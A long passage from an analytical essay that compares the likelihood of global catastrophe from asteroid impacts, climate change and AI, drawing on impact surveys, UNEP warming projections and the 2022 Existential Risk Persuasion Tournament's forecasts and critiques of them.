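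There are still reasons to expect the public to underrate rare disasters. Gaskell cites Jonathan Wiener's "tragedy of the uncommons", people's tendency to neglect dangers they have never experienced. When she ran her survey, a pandemic and a war involving a nuclear power were both in the news, and pandemics and nuclear war ranked just behind climate change. Willis and colleagues cite the psychologist Paul Slovic, who found that people's concern grows more and more slowly as the number of deaths rises. Someone who feels much the same about a million deaths as about a billion will tend to undervalue preventing the largest catastrophes. Public deliberation, which Willis and colleagues also recommend, might correct some of this because it gives people time to hear the evidence, as an opinion survey does not.

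### Budgets rank the risks anyway

The obvious reply to all these objections is that anyone with a budget has to rank. As GCRI points out, a philanthropist can donate any given dollar only once. A government that spends more on climate research than on AI safety has chosen between them, even if it never compared them. If it refuses to state its criteria, habit and lobbying are likely to determine the choice, and outsiders can't check the reasoning.

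A budget decision can imply a probability. At $10 million a life, the lives of 330 million Americans are worth $3,300 trillion. A programme that costs $1 billion a year and halves the risk of extinction is then worth its cost if the yearly chance of extinction is more than about 1 in 1.65 million. Officials who believe that the programme would work, but turn it down because the probability is unknowable, are acting as if they knew it was below that figure. They could reasonably doubt that the programme would work, or reject cost-benefit analysis for risks of this kind, but they would have to argue for either position.

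RAND's recommendations also contain an order of priority. Willis and colleagues advise governments to make plans where the evidence is good enough and to pay for research where it is not. Governments would plan first for small asteroids and climate-related disasters, and respond to misaligned AI with research, international talks and strategies that can change as more becomes known. This is a sensible way to avoid wasting money on measures that may not work. But if the least understood hazard is also the largest, people would go longest without protection from it. Willis and colleagues recognise this danger and compare it to searching only under the lamppost, where the light is.

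The reply shows that people have to compare the hazards, but not that they need a single number to do so. A government could publish its probabilities as ranges, list deaths separately from other kinds of harm, and show how the ranking changes with the weights. Some decisions, such as whether to pay for the search for dangerous asteroids, would not depend on the ranking.

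## How likely are a catastrophic impact and extreme warming?

Of the three hazards, asteroid impact has the most reliable probability estimate, because astronomers can calculate it in several ways and get roughly similar answers. Climate scientists also know a good deal about how far the world will warm this century, but much less about whether severe warming would bring down a civilisation.

### How often asteroids hit

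The oldest evidence of impacts is craters, and the Moon is the best place to count them because it has no oceans, winds or moving plates to erase them (*Planetary Exploration Horizon 2061 Report, Chapter 3*, 2022). Scientists date a patch of lunar rock, count its craters and work out how often craters of each size form. An asteroid one kilometre wide leaves a lunar crater about 20 kilometres across, and the Earth is hit about 20 times as often as the Moon.

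Telescopes provide a second estimate, but they miss most small or distant objects, so researchers correct the counts. If a survey would have caught only one in four asteroids of a certain size and orbit, each one it did catch counts as four. Nesvorný and colleagues (2024) made such corrections in *NEOMOD 3* and also used infrared observations, because in visible light a small, bright asteroid looks the same as a large, dark one. They estimate that about 830 near-Earth objects are more than a kilometre wide and about 20,000 are more than 140 metres wide. These numbers imply a rate of lunar cratering between two standard estimates from crater counts.

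The last step is to calculate how often such objects collide with the Earth. Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025), in *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, simulated 5 million objects over 150 years, and three of them hit. That gives each object a yearly chance of

3 ÷ (5 million × 150) = 1 in 250 million

Multiplying this by an estimated 22,800 objects over 140 metres gives one impact every 11,000 years. That estimate rests on only three hits, so one more would have changed it to 8,300 years and one fewer to 17,000. Nesvorný's team puts the interval at about 20,000 years. The astronomer Ernst Öpik reached almost the same figure in 1958, long before modern surveys.

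The table combines these results with the frequencies that Willis and colleagues give in their RAND study.

| Diameter | Average time between impacts | Chance of at least one in a century | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 30 m | 100 years | about 2 in 3 | Willis and colleagues |
| Over 140 m | 20,000 years | 1 in 200 | Nesvorný and colleagues |
| About 300 m | 100,000 years | 1 in 1,000 | Willis and colleagues |
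| Over 1 km | 640,000 years | 1 in 6,400 | Nesvorný and colleagues |
| About 3 km | 10 million years | 1 in 100,000 | Willis and colleagues |
| Over 5 km | 33 million years | 1 in 330,000 | Nesvorný and colleagues |

For rare impacts, the chance per century is simply 100 years divided by the interval.

The two sources agree well on large objects. Interpolating between Nesvorný's figures (along a straight line on logarithmic scales) puts 300-metre impacts about 77,000 years apart and 3-kilometre impacts about 9.5 million years apart. The agreement does not extend to small objects. Telescopes find few 10-metre asteroids because they are so faint, and fireball cameras record few because they hit so rarely. *A Near-Earth Object Model Calibrated to Earth Impactors* (2025) reports that estimates of the time between 10-metre impacts range from 2–3 years to 20–40 years. Interpolating from those figures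 puts 30-metre impacts about 100 to 500 years apart, so Willis and colleagues' 100 years is at the short end of that range.

This uncertainty matters to anyone planning for the loss of a city, but it barely affects a ranking of global catastrophes. The weakest part of that ranking is the estimate of how many people a large impact would kill. Nugent and colleagues note that researchers have almost no data for checking models of the global effects, so they rely on evidence from ancient impacts, volcanic eruptions and nuclear tests. Estimates of average yearly deaths are uncertain for the same reason. In Scientific American's *Competing Catastrophes*, Mark Boslough, co-author of one such estimate, says that about half of its deaths come from impacts above an assumed threshold for global catastrophe.

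### What the surveys have already ruled out

Astronomers can calculate the path of an asteroid they have found and so find out whether it will hit in the coming century. An average impact rate doesn't include this information, so it gives the same probability for every century.

*The hazardous km-sized NEOs of the next thousands of years* (2023) describes two conditions for an impact. The asteroid's orbit must pass very close to the Earth's, and both bodies must reach that place at the same time. If the orbits never come close enough, astronomers can dismiss the asteroid without working out the timing. For other asteroids, they calculate all the paths that fit the observations and see what share end in a collision.

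Willis and colleagues report that astronomers have found most of the asteroids more than a kilometre wide that could hit the Earth, and that none of these poses a risk for at least a century. The remaining danger comes from the rest:

present risk = average risk × share of objects not yet found

If astronomers have found 95 per cent of these asteroids, for example, the chance of such an impact this century falls from 1 in 6,400 to 1 in 128,000. The chance probably falls further for the largest asteroids, which are the easiest to see.

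The correction is much smaller for objects over 140 metres. *The NEO Surveyor Near Earth Asteroid Known Object Model* (Grav, Mainzer and colleagues, 2023) estimates that astronomers had found about 38 per cent of them, while other studies put the share as high as 55 per cent. The correction therefore lowers the chance of an impact from 1 in 200 a century to between about 1 in 320 and 1 in 440. The catalogue has grown since, but *The Asteroid Hunter* (Universe Today, 2026) still puts it at fewer than half of an estimated 25,000 such objects.

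The formula assumes that undiscovered asteroids have similar orbits to the known ones. Nugent and colleagues think this is likely, because impact estimates have changed so little as astronomers have found many more asteroids. The reassurance also holds only for a limited time, because small uncertainties in an orbit grow. Over thousands of years, astronomers can calculate only how often an asteroid will come near the Earth, so later generations will have to keep checking.

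Congress told NASA to find 90 per cent of near-Earth objects over 140 metres by 2020, and NASA missed the deadline. It now plans to launch NEO Surveyor, the first space telescope designed specifically for this search, in September 2027. The telescope will detect asteroids' heat instead of reflected sunlight, so it will pick up even very dark ones. It will also search the sky towards the Sun, where ground-based telescopes have trouble observing. NASA's *NEO Surveyor’s Sunshade Gets Inspected* shows the six-metre sunshade under inspection in Colorado in July 2026.

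NEO Surveyor's mission should last at least five years. Grav's team expects it to detect about 77 per cent of the objects already in the catalogue. The 23 per cent it would miss make up about 9 per cent of all objects over 140 metres. If nobody else found any more, NEO Surveyor would have to detect about 81 per cent of all such objects for the combined catalogue to reach 90 per cent. The chance of an impact from the remaining tenth would then be about 1 in 2,000 a century. The search might also find an asteroid on course to hit Earth. The estimated risk would then rise sharply, but governments could try to deflect the asteroid.

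### Asteroid 2024 YR4

Astronomers discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 at the end of December 2024 and soon gave it a small chance of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032. The estimate passed 1 per cent on 27 January 2025. Two days later the International Asteroid Warning Network sent the UN's space office its first formal warning about an asteroid, according to Space Daily's *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold* (2026). Strickland (2026) reports in *New data shows asteroid 2024 YR4 will narrowly miss the moon* that the highest estimate was 3.1 per cent. Further observations soon ruled out an impact with the Earth.

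An impact probability that rises and then collapses is normal for an asteroid that will miss, and does not mean that astronomers raised a false alarm. After early observations, the asteroid could still be anywhere along a long stretch of space on the date in question. Suppose that the stretch is 410,000 kilometres long and every point on it is equally likely. The Earth is about 12,700 kilometres wide, so it covers 3.1 per cent of the stretch. If new observations halve the stretch and the Earth is still inside, the chance of impact doubles to 6.2 per cent, although the asteroid's path has not changed. Once the stretch no longer includes the Earth, the chance drops to zero. About 31 of every 32 asteroids with a 3.1 per cent chance of impact should miss.

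Astronomers took longer to rule out an impact on the Moon. By June 2025 they estimated the chance at 4.3 per cent, and the asteroid had become so faint that they did not expect to observe it again until 2028. But two researchers obtained time on the James Webb Space Telescope, which observed it on 18 and 26 February 2026. *Webb observations confirm safe lunar pass for asteroid 2024 YR4* (Oxford, 2026) reports that it appeared about 22 pixels away from where it would have been on a collision course. According to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon*, it will pass the Moon at a distance of more than 20,000 kilometres. *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, September 2026) puts its diameter at about 61 metres and rules out any impact on the Earth or the Moon for at least 100 years.

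An asteroid of that size does not threaten civilisation. In a scenario that Willis and colleagues describe, one explodes near a medium-sized American city and probably kills tens of thousands of people. The example is useful because observations settled the question in little more than a year, regardless of what anyone had thought beforehand.

### Long-period comets

Surveys can't rule out comet impacts in the same way. A long-period comet takes at least 200 years to orbit the Sun and spends nearly all of that time too far away for any telescope to see. *How much earlier would LSST have discovered currently known long-period comets?* (2024) counts 670 known ones, plus 492 comets on open orbits with no defined period. Knowing about these comets is little help in predicting which will arrive next.

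A large comet could be discovered only months before it hit the Earth. According to *Don't Forget To Look Up* (2022), a space telescope discovered Comet NEOWISE, which is about 5 kilometres wide, on 27 March 2020, and the comet passed closest to the Earth on 23 July. If it had been on a collision course, people would have had less than four months to respond before an impact with the energy of at least 10 million megatons of TNT.

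Meteor showers might give astronomers more warning of an approaching comet. A comet leaves a trail of dust along its orbit, and the dust burns up as meteors where the Earth crosses the trail. Astronomers can calculate the orbit from the meteors and search along it for the comet. *How Meteor Showers Can Guide the Search for Long Period Comets* (2024) estimates that this would add about 12 years of warning for the largest comets in its sample, a little over one year for the smallest, and five years on average. The method only works for comets that have passed through the inner solar system before and left dust in the Earth's path.

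Willis and colleagues estimate that a comet impact is less than 1 per cent as likely as an asteroid impact. But most asteroids are small, while comets tend to be larger and faster, so comets probably make up a bigger share of the impacts that could end a civilisation. That share grows as astronomers rule out impacts by large asteroids.

### Emissions and the warming they imply

Asteroid impacts occur at a natural rate, whereas the chance of a climate catastrophe depends on what people do. To estimate that chance, researchers must predict how much greenhouse gas people will emit, how strongly the climate will respond, and how much harm a given amount of warming will do.

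The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) covers the first two steps in its yearly Emissions Gap Report. The 2026 edition, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026), projects 2.8°C of warming by 2100 under current policies, and more after that. Warming would be 2.6°C if countries carried out their climate pledges, and about 2.1°C if they also met their net-zero targets. The world has already warmed by about 1.4°C.

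| UNEP report | Warming by 2100, current policies | Warming by 2100, pledges carried out |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.1°C | 2.6–2.8°C |
| 2025 | 2.8°C | 2.3–2.5°C |
| 2026 | 2.8°C | 2.6°C |

Some of these changes have causes other than new climate policies. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) attributes 0.1°C of that year's improvement to changes in the agency's methods. The outlook worsened in 2026 because the United States formally left the Paris Agreement and researchers revised past emissions upwards, a co-author of the report says in NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century*.

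Even so, the outlook is much better than it was a decade ago. Before the 2015 Paris Agreement, scientists said that warming could reach 5°C, according to e-mc2.gr's *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action*. Scenarios with very high emissions have lost favour because they assume a great expansion of coal, but coal use has shrunk in Europe and North America. Willis and colleagues think those scenarios would become plausible again only if emissions rebounded rapidly.

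UNEP estimates that five years of carbon dioxide emissions at the present rate, about 200 billion tonnes, add around 0.1°C to peak warming. On that estimate, a resurgence in emissions alone would have to add about 2,400 billion tonnes to what current policies imply to raise warming from 2.8°C to 4°C. Spread over the rest of the century, that is an extra 32 billion tonnes a year, or four fifths of what the world emits now. It is also about 240 times the rise in US emissions in 2025, which was 133 million tonnes. UNEP singled out that rise, partly caused by a recovery in coal power, as far larger than any other country's.

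Total greenhouse gas emissions were 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025, almost the same as in 2024, and UNEP cannot yet tell whether they have peaked. People have made the worst scenarios unlikely, but they have not started the rapid cuts that would keep warming below 2°C.

### The chance of passing 4°C or 6°C

Very high emissions are unlikely, so extreme warming would require the climate to respond more strongly than scientists expect. Willis and colleagues give a best estimate of 3°C for climate sensitivity, with a long tail of possible values extending above 5°C.

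Their figure of less than 1 per cent for warming above 4°C comes from a distribution in their climate chapter, which they took from UNEP's 2022 report. The distribution covers the 21st century and assumes policies and Paris commitments as they stood in 2022.

| Warming in the 21st century | Probability |
|---|---|
| Below 1.5°C | 0% |
| 1.5–2°C | 7% |
| 2–2.5°C | 37% |
| 2.5–3°C | 36% |
| 3–4°C | 19% |
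| Above 4°C | 1% |

The chapter thus puts the chance at 1 per cent, slightly higher than the figure in the study's summary. UNEP's latest projection of 2.8°C is well within the table's most likely range, so the distribution is still a reasonable guide. Willis and colleagues give no separate figure for 6°C, but the chance must be lower than for 4°C, and is probably much lower.

The date matters because the oceans take centuries to warm fully. If carbon dioxide settled at 560 ppm, eventual warming would equal the climate sensitivity. The IPCC gives about a two in three chance that the sensitivity is between 2.5 and 4°C. If the remaining third is split evenly between higher and lower values, eventual warming would have about a 1 in 6 chance of exceeding 4°C, though few people alive today would see it. The chance of exceeding 6°C would be less than 1 in 20, since the IPCC is 95 per cent confident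 that the sensitivity is below 5°C.

Wagner and Weitzman's 10 per cent chance of more than 6°C was also an estimate of eventual warming. It would still be reasonable if the concentration rose to 700 ppm and stayed there. Warming of that size would then require a climate sensitivity of 4.5°C or more, which has a probability between 1 in 20 and 1 in 6 under the IPCC's ranges. The best reason to lower the estimate is that emissions are no longer on course to produce such a concentration. But a government that cares about future centuries should not treat RAND's 1 per cent as the whole chance of extreme warming.

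### From warming to catastrophe

There is no agreed level of harm at which warming becomes a global catastrophe. Willis and colleagues use the threshold from "Climate Endgame", the death of a quarter of the world's population, now about 2 billion people. They found no published study that suggests a single event on that scale, and no evidence that a failure of the world's food supply or the spread of disease could cause one. They cite a projection of 529,000 climate-related deaths a year by 2050. At that rate, about 53 million people would die in a century, less than 3 per cent of the threshold.

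Pielke points out in *Global Existential Risks* that the RAND study does not identify climate change as an existential risk. That is a fair reading, but Willis and colleagues also say that a chain of failures, from drought to hunger to conflict, could pose a catastrophic or existential risk. They add that nobody understands these chains well enough to say how likely they are. A projection that adds up deaths from separate causes, such as heat or hunger, will miss most of this danger.

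Kemp and colleagues argue that few researchers have looked into whether warming could cause mass death. If they are right, the lack of studies showing that it would is weak evidence of safety. *A Fate Worse Than Warming?*, a chapter on the dangers of artificially cooling the planet, also notes how little information there is on high-end warming.

Researchers have published many more probabilities for tipping points, but the ranges are very wide. The estimates below come from studies that Willis and colleagues collected.

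| Event | Moderate warming | High warming |
|---|---|---|
| Warming passes the level at which the loss of Greenland's ice sheet becomes irreversible | 0–75% | 80–90% |
| The Amazon rainforest collapses by 2100 | 5–95% | 30–100% |
| The El Niño cycle changes significantly by 2100 | 0–40% | 1–70% |

Estimates of the chance that the West Antarctic ice sheet will collapse within 200 years range from 5 to 100 per cent. Estimates of the yearly chance that harvests will fail in several major farming regions range from 0.25 to 50 per cent even in today's climate, depending on the regions and crops. The top figure can't refer to worldwide famines, because they would then happen about every other year.

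Many of these estimates are old, including the Amazon and El Niño figures, which come from a survey of experts published in 2009. Newer evidence suggests that some thresholds are closer than scientists once thought. Qazinform's *World ‘very likely’ to exceed 1.5C climate goal in next decade*, a 2025 news report, says the Earth is already too warm for most tropical coral reefs to survive, and that ice sheets and the Amazon could suffer lasting damage below 2°C. Willis and colleagues find that estimates of these risks have generally risen as the science has improved. Kemp (2023), in *The Era of Global Risk*, argues that many ecological threats look worse the more researchers learn about them. This partly offsets the good news about emissions, since 2.8°C of warming may do more harm than scientists expected it to when they were worrying about 5°C.

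Passing a tipping point does not mean that civilisation will collapse. An ice sheet takes centuries or longer to melt, so people would have time to leave the coasts, though at enormous cost. They would have far less time to respond to several failed harvests in a row.

A calculation shows the effect of this uncertainty. The chance of a global catastrophe is the probability of each level of warming multiplied by the chance that warming at that level causes a catastrophe, added over all levels. The table uses the probabilities from Willis and colleagues, but the figures in the third column are invented because no study provides them.

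| Warming this century | Probability | Invented chance that it causes a global catastrophe | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3°C | 73% | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| 3–4°C | 19% | 1% | 0.19% |
| Above 4°C | 1% | 10% | 0.10% |
| Total | | | 0.36% |

If the invented figures were all a hundred times lower, the total would be 0.0036 per cent. Current evidence can't show which total is closer to the truth. More than half of the risk in the example comes from warming of 3–4°C, because it is much more likely than anything higher. Researchers who study only the most extreme temperatures could therefore miss most of the danger.

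The few people who have estimated the chance that warming will cause permanent collapse or extinction, including Ord, relied heavily on judgement. Pamlin and Armstrong's two figures for climate change imply that about 1 in 500 disasters large enough to start a collapse would lead to an unrecoverable outcome. There are no historical cases from which to calculate that proportion.

The evidence is good enough, though, to compare warming with asteroids as a cause of global catastrophe this century. If every impact by an asteroid more than a kilometre wide caused a global catastrophe, the average impact rate would put the chance of one this century at 1 in 6,400. Warming above 4°C has a probability of 1 in 100, so it would pose the same risk if it led to catastrophe in 1 in 64 cases. If surveys have found 95 per cent of these asteroids, 1 in 1,280 cases would be enough, and it is hard to be confident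 that the true proportion is lower than that. Climate change therefore probably ranks above asteroids as a cause of global catastrophe. The ranking is less certain for extinction, because an asteroid about 10 kilometres wide wiped out the dinosaurs, while nobody has shown in comparable detail how warming could kill everyone.

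## How likely is an AI catastrophe, and can the figure be compared?

Estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe come mostly from asking people, because there are no past cases to count and the risk can't be calculated from physics. The most thorough attempt was the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to improve predictions. The same participants estimated several risks under the same rules, so their answers are easier to compare than figures from separate books and papers.

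### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) brought together 169 people from June to October 2022, according to its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. About half were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to two years. The rest were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, disease or existential risk in general. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, describes a four-stage process in which participants made forecasts, wrote out their reasons and revised both in teams, with FRI giving prizes for good explanations.

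Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 any time soon, so FRI used "reciprocal scoring" for dates after 2030. Participants also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would answer, and those who came closest scored highest. The idea is that careful people who study the same evidence should end up near the truth, so the best way to predict their answers is to look for the truth oneself. This works only if study brings people closer to the truth and there is no easier way to guess the others' answers.

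Extinction meant a world population below 5,000, and a catastrophe meant that more than 10 per cent of humanity died within five years. The median estimates were as follows.

| Cause | Group | Extinction by 2100 | Catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI experts | 3% | 12% |
| AI | Superforecasters | 0.38% | 2.13% |
| Nuclear war | Superforecasters | 0.074% | 4% |
| Engineered pathogens | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.8% |
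| Natural pathogens | Superforecasters | 0.0018% | 1% |
| Non-human causes | Superforecasters | 0.0043% | 0.05% |
| Any cause | Superforecasters | 1% | 9.05% |

The figures for pathogens come from a survey after the tournament, because FRI's funders worried that a longer discussion might spread dangerous information.

Superforecasters thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction, and nearly 90 times as likely as non-human causes. But they thought nuclear war was almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe. So whether AI ranks first depends on whether the ranking covers extinction or catastrophe.

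Nuclear experts put the chance of extinction from nuclear war at 0.55 per cent. For both AI and nuclear war, the experts' estimate was seven or eight times that of the superforecasters, so AI ranks above nuclear war in either group's estimates. Mixing the groups distorts the comparison. Taking the AI figure from the experts and the nuclear figure from the superforecasters would make AI look 40 times as dangerous as nuclear war, instead of five times.

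One row can be roughly checked against measurements. The superforecasters put the chance of a catastrophe from non-human causes at 0.05 per cent, or 1 in 2,000. Asteroids more than a kilometre wide hit the Earth in about 1 century in 6,400. The superforecasters' higher figure is plausible, since it also covers other natural disasters.

### The missing figure for climate change

The published comparison has no row for climate change. The tournament included climate questions, but those FRI has since described are about global temperature and clean technology, such as the cost of hydrogen and the share of electricity from solar and wind. None of them is about whether warming will cause extinction.

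The risk of extinction from other causes cannot be found by subtracting the superforecasters' separate estimates from their estimate for all causes. The separate estimates add up to about 0.47 per cent and the estimate for all causes is 1 per cent, a difference of 0.53 points. But FRI asked about the total separately, and medians for each cause need not add up to the median for the total. If three people each see a 1 per cent risk of extinction, one from AI, one from war and one from disease, the median for each cause is zero and the median for the total is 1 per cent, although no cause is missing.

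The tournament can therefore support ranking AI above asteroids, but not above climate change. A reader could borrow Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 for climate change, which is about a quarter of the superforecasters' figure for AI. That gap is much narrower than the factor of 100 in Ord's own table. The comparison also mixes two definitions, since Ord counts permanent collapse as well as extinction.

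### How participants would divide money and researchers

In surveys before and after the tournament, FRI also asked participants to divide resources among the risks: an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers, and $50 billion in a world where nobody yet spent anything on preventing catastrophes.

Superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share in every case but one. The exception was in the later survey, where superforecasters gave the largest share of the $50 billion to nuclear risk and the second largest to AI. AI's share was also smaller on the $50 billion question than on the other two. Hadshar suggests that participants considered AI underfunded at the margin, even if superforecasters thought nuclear risk deserved more in total.

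Superforecasters ranked AI first for additional spending even though they thought a nuclear catastrophe was more likely. Their answers are evidence of where informed people would send money, but not of how much risk that money would remove.

### Why the estimates differ so much

Other estimates vary even more than those in the tournament. Hadshar lists figures for extinction or existential catastrophe from AI ranging from Ord's 10 per cent to 0.0005 per cent, a 20,000-fold difference. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus put extinction by 2100 at 1.9 per cent. At the lowest figure in Hadshar's list, AI would rank below non-human causes, using the superforecasters' estimate for the latter.

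Some of the disagreement might be about how soon powerful AI will arrive. The superforecasters placed more than nine tenths of the extinction risk from AI after 2050. FRI tested this in its later survey by asking participants to assume that AGI had arrived by 2070. AGI here means cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or transform the world as much as that would.

| Median among those who answered the survey | Superforecasters | AI experts |
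|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction by 2100 if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction by 2200 if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

The assumption more than quadruples the superforecasters' figure, but the experts' figure is still six times as high. The increase may also be misleading, because the later question, as Hadshar quotes it, was about human extinction and did not specify AI as the cause. Superforecasters already put the risk of extinction from any cause at 1 per cent.

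Selection probably explains part of the gap. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters, and concern about AI is common in that movement. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually interested in catastrophic risk.

Question wording can also change the answer. When FRI asked members of the public for odds, such as 1 in a million, instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower. An FRI employee thought the effect would be weaker among experts, who already had views, and superforecasters, who are used to probabilities, but even a much weaker effect would be large. If asking for percentages raises every estimate by the same factor, the order of risks within the tournament stays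 the same. It would still distort a comparison between a forecaster's percentage for AI and a measured rate for asteroids, because the wording affects only the forecast.

Further discussion did little to narrow the disagreement. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal article on the tournament, reports that neither side changed the other's views much in four months, despite incentives to share their best arguments. In the spring of 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters. They spent eight weeks reading, talking and looking for the evidence that would change their minds. The worried group's median for existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 per cent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. The institute chose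 these people because they disagreed, so their medians don't measure expert opinion in general.

The two groups agreed on more than those numbers show. Both thought it about 90 per cent likely that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The worried group saw a 40 per cent chance that AI would do severe harm over the next thousand years, such as extinction, a halving of the population or very low well-being, and the sceptics saw a 30 per cent chance. But the worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The worried group reasoned from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived.

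### The first check on accuracy

The answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions are now known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) compares them with the forecasts. Both groups underestimated AI, as shown by these probabilities they gave to the actual outcomes.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
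|---|---|---|
| Level reached on the MATH test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Level reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Level reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

By contrast, they overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the median forecast was 320,000 tonnes among superforecasters and 600,000 among experts.

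The experts did better on these AI questions, but the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and another that extends the current trend. Most importantly for the ranking, FRI found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and their beliefs about long-term risks, including extinction.

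The mistakes about AI are a reason to expect powerful systems sooner than the superforecasters did in 2022. They are much weaker evidence about what such systems would do, which is the subject of the largest disagreement.

People with the highest reciprocal scores, meaning those who best predicted other people's answers, gave lower estimates of AI risk. The median for extinction from AI was 0.088 per cent among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24 per cent among the top fifth of AI experts, a group of only five people. The lower figure is still 20 times the superforecasters' median for extinction from non-human causes. But the scores may reflect how well people know their colleagues. Superforecasters were no better than experts at predicting the experts' answers and scored higher only because they were better at predicting one another's.

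The organisers had anticipated this difficulty. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, published three months before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) call forecasting tournaments "misaligned" with the aim of producing useful forecasts of existential risk, because feedback comes too slowly and it is hard to find short-term events that reliably indicate long-term ones.

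### Probabilities without frequencies or physics

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not use these estimates at all. They consider the tournament the best exercise of its kind, but cite its results as evidence that such estimates are unreliable. A quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction at 12 per cent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero. These estimates differ by at least a hundredfold, even though the participants had debated the question for months.

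Narayanan and Kapoor describe three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. A forecaster can point to how often similar events have happened, derive the figure from a reliable theory, or cite a good record of past forecasts. Asteroid forecasters can combine past frequencies with physical theory.

Neither method works for AI. Forecasters have compared AI with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but none of these comparisons shows whether people will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it. Some researchers use the human brain's computing power to estimate how much AGI would need. Narayanan and Kapoor call the assumptions behind these estimates far weaker than those behind asteroid models. The estimates also don't address loss of control.

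That leaves the forecaster's record, which cannot settle the matter for rare events. Imagine two forecasters who predict events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent. The first always gives the true probability. The second does the same, but never goes below 1 per cent, and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk ten thousand times over. Call that minimum ε, so that ε = 0.01. The two differ on only 1 per cent of events, and only slightly even there. Under a common scoring rule based on logarithms, their average scores differ by roughly

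ε² = 0.0001

Luck makes scores vary far more than this. With a variance of about 0.1 per forecast, the uncertainty in an average over *N* forecasts is

√(0.1 ÷ *N*)

At 10 million forecasts, this is 0.0001, as large as the difference itself. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be confident which forecaster is better. Under the Brier score, another popular rule, it would take about a trillion.

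The same logarithmic rule infinitely penalizes anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, so an uncertain forecaster has a reason to err on the high side. People who think AI could transform the world are also more likely to study it, and those who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting.

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to adopt AI policies that would help at a range of risk levels, even if the risk is negligible. They oppose restrictions on AI development and think such restrictions would probably increase the danger.

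Aryeh Englander replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or harmful, and that policies should also do well if the risk turns out to be high. Ignoring the risk also implies an estimate of its probability, just as turning down a programme can. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who would limit people's freedom. That is a reasonable political principle, but it gives no information about the probability, and people who never agreed to the risk from AI could appeal to a similar principle.

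Their advice to prefer the superforecasters' estimates is weaker than their main argument. It rests on earlier research in which trained forecasters beat subject experts. In the 2025 check, the superforecasters showed no such advantage, and the experts did better on AI benchmarks. The contrast with asteroids is also weaker than the main argument, because it is sharpest for the chance of an impact and much less sharp for the death toll or for the step from severe warming to collapse.

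Another reader of the essay pointed out that comparing the probabilities of these disasters requires a baseline for each, meaning what would happen if nobody tried to prevent it. For asteroids, this is the natural rate of impacts. For climate change, it is roughly what people would emit if they had no reason to cut emissions. AI has no clear equivalent, because companies work on making their systems controllable in order to sell them. Forecasters who agree about the technology can still give different probabilities if they assume different amounts of this work.

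### Can better methods help?

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2024, first published in 2020) reviewed dozens of published estimates in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*. They rated ten methods on rigour, handling of uncertainty, accessibility (how easily a small research team could use them) and usefulness for policy. The methods that researchers had applied to the three hazards received these ratings.

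| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Usefulness | Applied to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapting large scientific models | High | High | Very low | High | Climate, asteroids |
| Extrapolating from past events | Low | Low | High | Low | Asteroids |
| One person's judgement | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low | Climate, asteroids |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | AI |
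| Opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | AI |

A fault tree breaks a disaster into the smaller failures that would have to occur and combines their probabilities. For AI, those probabilities are opinions. Beard and colleagues found that every source on AI depended at least partly on subjective judgement.

They recommended more structured ways of collecting opinions, such as the Delphi technique, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and answer again. The tournament two years later had much in common with this proposal, and its results suggest that structured methods can show why experts disagree without bringing them to agreement.

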